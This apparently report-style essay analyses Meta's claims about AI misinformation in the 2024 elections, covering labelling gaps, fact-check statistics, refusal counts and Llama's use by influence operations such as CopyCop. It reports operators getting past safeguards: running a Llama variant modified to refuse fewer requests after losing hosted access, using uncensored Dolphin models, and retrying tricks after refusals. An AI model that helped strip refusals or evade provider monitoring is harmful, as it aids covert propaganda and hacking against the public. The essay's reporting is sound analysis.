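Shortly before the US vote, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, collected suspected AI images about the election from Facebook Pages, including pictures of invented military veterans who endorsed candidates. Facebook had not labelled any of the misleading images in the study as AI-made, and its reporting tools gave users no clear way to report a picture as AI-made. Posts from Pages with administrators outside the US had gathered 1.5 million interactions. The researchers searched for Pages that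 posted this material, so their results show that a person could find plenty of AI images that Facebook's systems had not labelled, but not that Facebook missed every AI image on the site.

Meta's labelling still had large gaps in 2026. The Oversight Board reported that the company could automatically label only still images, and only by reading metadata that many, but not all, AI tools attach and that users can easily remove. For video and audio, Meta relied on the person who posted the file to disclose that it was AI-made, which someone running a fake news page is unlikely to do. Meta could add a stronger "High Risk AI" label only after its in-house policy staff had reviewed the post. In the Haifa case, they reviewed the video only after the Board had taken up the complaint, and then decided it was too late for a label to matter.

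The Board also cited a test by the publication Indicator, in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools carried the expected origin data and were properly labeled. If Meta cannot consistently label this content, it is unlikely to be able to reliably count AI content made with other companies' tools.

This evidence shows that Meta had no good way of finding the AI content its fact-checkers had missed, not that the true share was high. A missing label does not lower the under-1% figure, because fact-checkers can still rate an unlabelled fake.

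### Why the share says little about the effect

In a percentage of fact-checks, a picture that 50 people saw counts the same as a video that 50 million saw. During the Israel-Iran war, the BBC found that three deceptive AI videos had received a combined 100 million-plus views, a figure the Oversight Board repeated. If fact-checkers rated 1,000 items that month, those three videos would be 0.3% of them.

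Even a count of views would not measure effects on an election. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) explain that AI misinformation can change an election only if people see it, pay attention to it and find it persuasive. Each step is difficult. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they trust. The people who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it, and they already had plenty. More supply therefore does not automatically mean more consumption, and a large AI share could simply mean that propagandists had switched tools.

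Research on persuasion supports the same conclusion. Simon and Altay cited a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. These studies examined campaigning in general, mostly in the United States. An average effect of zero also does not rule out that a particular fake could matter at a particular moment in a close race. Simon and Altay acknowledged that AI content could have more influence where people have little other information.

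Fakes can also do harm that counting them doesn't measure. Once people know that AI can produce convincing video, a politician can dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. The Oversight Board saw such claims in early 2026, during the protests in Iran and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president. Fact-checks that confirm such footage is real don't add to the total of AI misinformation.

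### After the fact-checkers left

In January 2025, about a month after Meta cited its fact-checkers' ratings as evidence, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its US fact-checking programme. Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and when a CNN reporter asked him whether the change was a response to his threats, he said "Probably, yeah," according to PolitiFact.

Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with Community Notes, so it had no American partners' ratings with which to repeat its calculation for the midterm elections of November 2026. Community Notes don't rate posts as "False" or "Altered", and there is no obvious way to calculate the old percentage from them.

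Meta still had fact-checkers elsewhere, and they and others were finding more AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of BOOM's fact-checks that involved AI doubled from 108 to 219, while its total output fell. EDMO called its 16% for December 2025 a new record, after a steady rise. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, by the British organisation Full Fact, described a "step change in volume" that year. Fact-checkers may have looked for AI more often or become better at spotting it, but that alone is unlikely to explain a doubling in one year at BOOM. Even if the under-1% figure was accurate for 2024, it is not a guide to 2026.

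Meta does not appear to have published a comparable figure for 2025 or for any election in 2026. Its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 covers elections in Norway, the Czech Republic, Ireland and the Netherlands. The report's headline figures cover removed ads and fake accounts in detail, but do not include AI's share of fact-checked misinformation. Meta was still using outside fact-checkers across the EU at the time, so it could have calculated that share for at least the three elections in EU countries.

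## Llama and what Meta cannot see

Fact-checks and takedowns happen after content appears on Facebook or Instagram. A company that hosts a generative model can see what people ask it to make before any of it is posted. In 2024 Meta could see requests to its own image generator, but not requests to downloaded Llama models.

### What the 590,000 refusals measure

In the month before the US election, Meta refused 590,000 requests, roughly 20,000 a day, for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden. Clegg presented the refusals as part of Meta's effort to stop people making election deepfakes. The total is a poor measure of attempted deception, because a request for a picture of Trump riding a dinosaur counts the same as a request for a fake photo of his arrest. One person can also produce many refusals. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) described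 people who tried one trick after another in a single session when Meta's AI refused to help them with hacking.

Clegg did not say how many such requests the filter let through, so readers can't tell whether it missed 1,000, which would make it very good, or 500,000, which would make it bad. The count of blocked requests also doesn't show how many people gave up and how many went to another company's generator.

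Because Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, ran on the company's own servers, Meta could also impose temporary rules on its answers. Before the election, Meta required the chatbot to answer questions about when and how to vote with links to authoritative sources. On election day, the chatbot also had to send people elsewhere for certain questions about candidates and results until several news organisations had projected a winner.

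None of this works on a downloaded copy of Llama. Meta released the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and let most businesses use its successor from that July, under Meta's own licence. The rules for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, forbid people to use it for disinformation or fake online engagement, or to pass off its output as human writing. These rules cover most of what an influence operation would want from a language model. But Meta can enforce them only if it finds out who broke them, and a downloaded copy doesn't report its use to Meta. Meta trains Llama to refuse some requests, but people can alter a model once they have it. A licence is also unlikely to deter an operator working for a foreign intelligence service.

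### The tip about Ghana

In November 2024 OpenAI disrupted a campaign that was using ChatGPT to influence Ghana's December presidential election. The campaign posed as a youth movement called Empowering Ghana, praised Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia and criticised his opponent, John Mahama. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) linked the campaign to DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it knew with other companies.

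That information covered only a small part of the activity on Meta's apps, and Meta's investigators found the rest. According to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta removed 42 Facebook accounts, one Page and 33 Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $10,200 on ads.

OpenAI could see how the campaign manufactured its support. The operators would ask ChatGPT for 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, then post all 30 from a single account under one of their own posts. Many of the campaign's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, so OpenAI estimated that most of those posts had received between zero and two comments from real people. The network's following of about 880,000 Instagram accounts also looked fake. The vast majority were outside Ghana, and more than half of the main account's followers also followed one particular account about Australian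 legislation. On X, where the numbers were more believable, the campaign had 1,535 followers.

Meta might well have caught this network without help. Its automated systems had already disabled many of the fake accounts, and 30 comments in a row from one account is suspicious whether or not AI wrote them. But Meta cited OpenAI for the finding that AI had written the comments.

If the operators had used a downloaded Llama model instead, no company would have had a record of their prompts or been able to send the tip. Meta might still have removed the accounts, but it would probably have known only that some of the profile photos looked AI-generated. This matters beyond Ghana because Meta's judgement that AI brought covert networks only "incremental" gains depends on knowing what the networks used AI for. That is easiest to learn when they use a hosted model whose provider monitors its use.

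Besides the tip about Ghana, Meta received one after OpenAI banned accounts that were writing about the American and British elections. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reported that Meta confirmed a related Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network. Meta has also given OpenAI a lead, after which OpenAI banned accounts connected to a suspected Cambodian scam.

Even the owner of a hosted model may see only a few of an operation's requests, and those may look like ordinary office work. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) noted that operators frequently use several companies' models, perhaps for secrecy or to find out which works best. Meta argued that the harm can be easier to recognise where operators post the results. That is a good argument for investigating social media accounts, but investigators still do better with evidence from both the models and the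 accounts, as they had in Ghana.

In the same report, Meta said it had limited its discussion of AI mainly to abuse on its own platforms, and hoped to say more later about attempted misuse of its own models. It began to do so in August 2026, when it analyzed about a month of prompts to its hosted assistant, Meta AI, that its software had flagged as possible cyber misuse. Nearly 92% of them involved code for exploiting software flaws. Meta had also seen one user polish fake Meta security alerts, even removing the emojis to make them look more professional. A company that hosts a model can see a deception while a user is still drafting it. But this analysis was about hacking rather than propaganda, and it didn't cover Llama running on other people's machines.

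### CopyCop

The best-documented influence operation linked to Llama is a Russian network known as CopyCop or Storm-1516, which runs fake local news sites. Researchers attribute the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow. In October 2024 The Washington Post described more than 150 documents, obtained by a European intelligence service, that showed payments to Dougan from an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dougan denied running the sites or taking Russian money.

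According to the Post, the sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems in the spring of 2024. Dougan pushed for a server that could generate its own AI content, and had one by the summer. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Moscow institute that directed the work, and said in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* that the GRU had helped pay for the server, a network of at least 100 websites and the rent on the apartment that housed the server. So the controls on hosted AI may have caused Dougan real trouble, but only until he had his own server.

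Neither the Post nor the Treasury named the model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concluded that it was probably a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse fewer requests. Dougan had mentioned a modified Llama model at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, and a script he showed on French television used software for running models locally. Some of the articles contained stray model output, including a statement that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. The closest cutoff for a Llama model is March 2023, though a model's output about its own cutoff can be wrong.

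This is strong evidence that CopyCop ran its own model and fairly good evidence that the model was Llama. Recorded Future also suggested two specific versions, but partly because they were the most popular, which is weak evidence. All of these clues date from 2025, so they don't prove that the server was running Llama before the 2024 election.

CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, some in languages it had not used before, such as Turkish and Swahili. It is much less clear how much Llama added to its audience. A researcher at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the Post that the network's material had drawn 64 million views since September 2023, up from 37.7 million in May 2024, before the new server. If both figures are running totals, CopyCop gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and about 5.3 million a month afterwards, a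 small increase for the last months of a presidential campaign.

The most successful fakes that the Post named were also video and audio, while Llama 3 writes text. One fake video accusing Walz of abusing a student received nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. Researchers thought it probably came from Dougan's network. The AI-written articles seem to be mostly filler that makes a fake newspaper look real until the operators need it for a fabricated story. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that social media users had shared little or none of CopyCop's new AI-written content. A year later, 29 of the network's 35 new American sites had published only rewritten news.

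The switch to a private model may also have made the articles worse. Recorded Future thought modified models follow instructions less reliably. One "exclusive" about Russian plans to retaliate against Ukraine, for example, ended with a note saying that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.

### Two cases that are easy to mistake for Llama operations

In *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University study, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 replies to real users since January 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives and mostly supported Republican candidates, with some posts about baseball and hockey to disguise their purpose. Some of their posts also revealed the language models they used. In May, one account told a senator that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, many posts included the name of Dolphin,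 a family of models modified to refuse fewer requests.

Some versions of Dolphin are based on Llama, but the ones Linvill and Warren referred to were based on models from Mistral, a French company. The study therefore documents a switch from a hosted model to an open-weight one, but not the use of Llama. The network posted far more after the switch, but Trump and Biden also debated in late June, which may explain the increase just as well.

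By mid-September the network had received 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts. A typical post got several dozen views. If the average was 30, the whole campaign got about 4 million views, a lot for accounts with almost no real followers but very little for a US presidential election. Linvill said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. Collier reports in *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* that the researchers found the network only on X, which removed many of the accounts after NBC News asked about them.

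The other case does involve Llama, but it was a surveillance project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a group of users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest. The code most often specified Llama 3.1 for the analysis. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had run the tool, and it knew about Llama only because the operators had brought their code to ChatGPT.

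Researchers learned about the models in all of these cases because the operators were careless or talked about their software. Operators who proofread their posts and don't discuss their software would leave much less evidence. The public record contains one well-supported case. There may be more, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

### The case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them, and that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check.

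Defenders use Llama too. Meta cites Counterfake, a Turkish company that uses it to catch sellers of counterfeit goods, and Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation that uses it to analyse reports of online harm and remove private details from them. Meta has also released tools that help other developers protect their AI systems from attack. These benefits are real, but they mostly concern fraud, abuse and hacking, and they do not make up for the missing record of what propagandists ask Llama to write.

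Meta's stronger argument is that influence operations fail at distribution. The Ghana campaign used a capable hosted model but attracted almost no genuine comments, and the bots on X used an open-weight model but got very few likes. If operators can't find an audience, it matters less who supplies their text.

It also matters less if influence operators can easily get the text from someone else. They have kept using hosted models, even though the models' owners can watch and ban users. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network from China that used ChatGPT for a campaign against American data centres, although OpenAI does not allow access from China. A Russian operation combined ChatGPT with other companies' video tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) included influence operations among the misuse of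 its Claude models. Operators also have plenty of open-weight alternatives to Llama. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a large Chinese operation that ran models locally, especially Chinese ones. If Meta had never released Llama, Dougan could probably have used a model from Mistral.

These cases show that operators can manage without Llama, but not that they rarely use it. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find. Nobody can do that for Llama, so it would appear in fewer reports even if operators used it as often as those companies' models.

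### Meta's conflict of interest

Llama gave Meta a further reason to prefer a reassuring finding about 2024. Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, and he hoped Llama would become an industry standard. Evidence that propagandists were using open-weight models would have helped anyone who wanted to restrict them. Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, defended his work to Collier by comparing language models to knives, cars and chainsaws, which people can also misuse. That is a fair point about tools, but Meta both developed Llama and reported on the misuse of generative AI, and no one else could check most of the evidence behind its verdict.

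However, people outside Meta drew similar conclusions. Linvill, who had no product to defend, doubted that AI posts would sway many voters. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, also rated the Ghana campaign's impact as low, although it had its own reasons to want ChatGPT to look harmless. Meta has since published less convenient findings, including that every influence network in its August 2026 report used AI.

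The objection that Meta measured only its own platforms is harder to answer. Low reach on Facebook is weak evidence of low reach on X, Telegram or hundreds of fake news sites. Meta was badly placed to see how CopyCop produced or distributed its fakes, because the AI ran on a private server and the most successful fakes spread on X. Clegg's statement noted the Russian videos on X and Telegram but did not mention Llama.

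### From Llama to Muse

Whether Meta's newer models, called Muse, reduce the conflict of interest depends on whether Meta lets people download the strongest of them. The safeguards in its August 2026 report don't show whether it does, because a company can offer a model as a hosted product and also publish its weights, as Meta did with Llama.

If Meta keeps the weights to itself, it will be able to observe misuse of its models, as OpenAI did with the Ghana campaign. It could warn other companies about influence operations and publish the cases it finds. It would not have to defend a decision to release those models, but it would have OpenAI's incentive to play down the misuse of a product it runs. If Meta publishes the weights, it will be as unable to see misuse of downloaded copies as it was with Llama, and those copies will be more capable.

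Meta can't recall the copies of Llama that people already have. Rewriting news articles for a fake local paper does not take a very powerful model, and Recorded Future thought CopyCop was using versions based on the smallest Llama 3.
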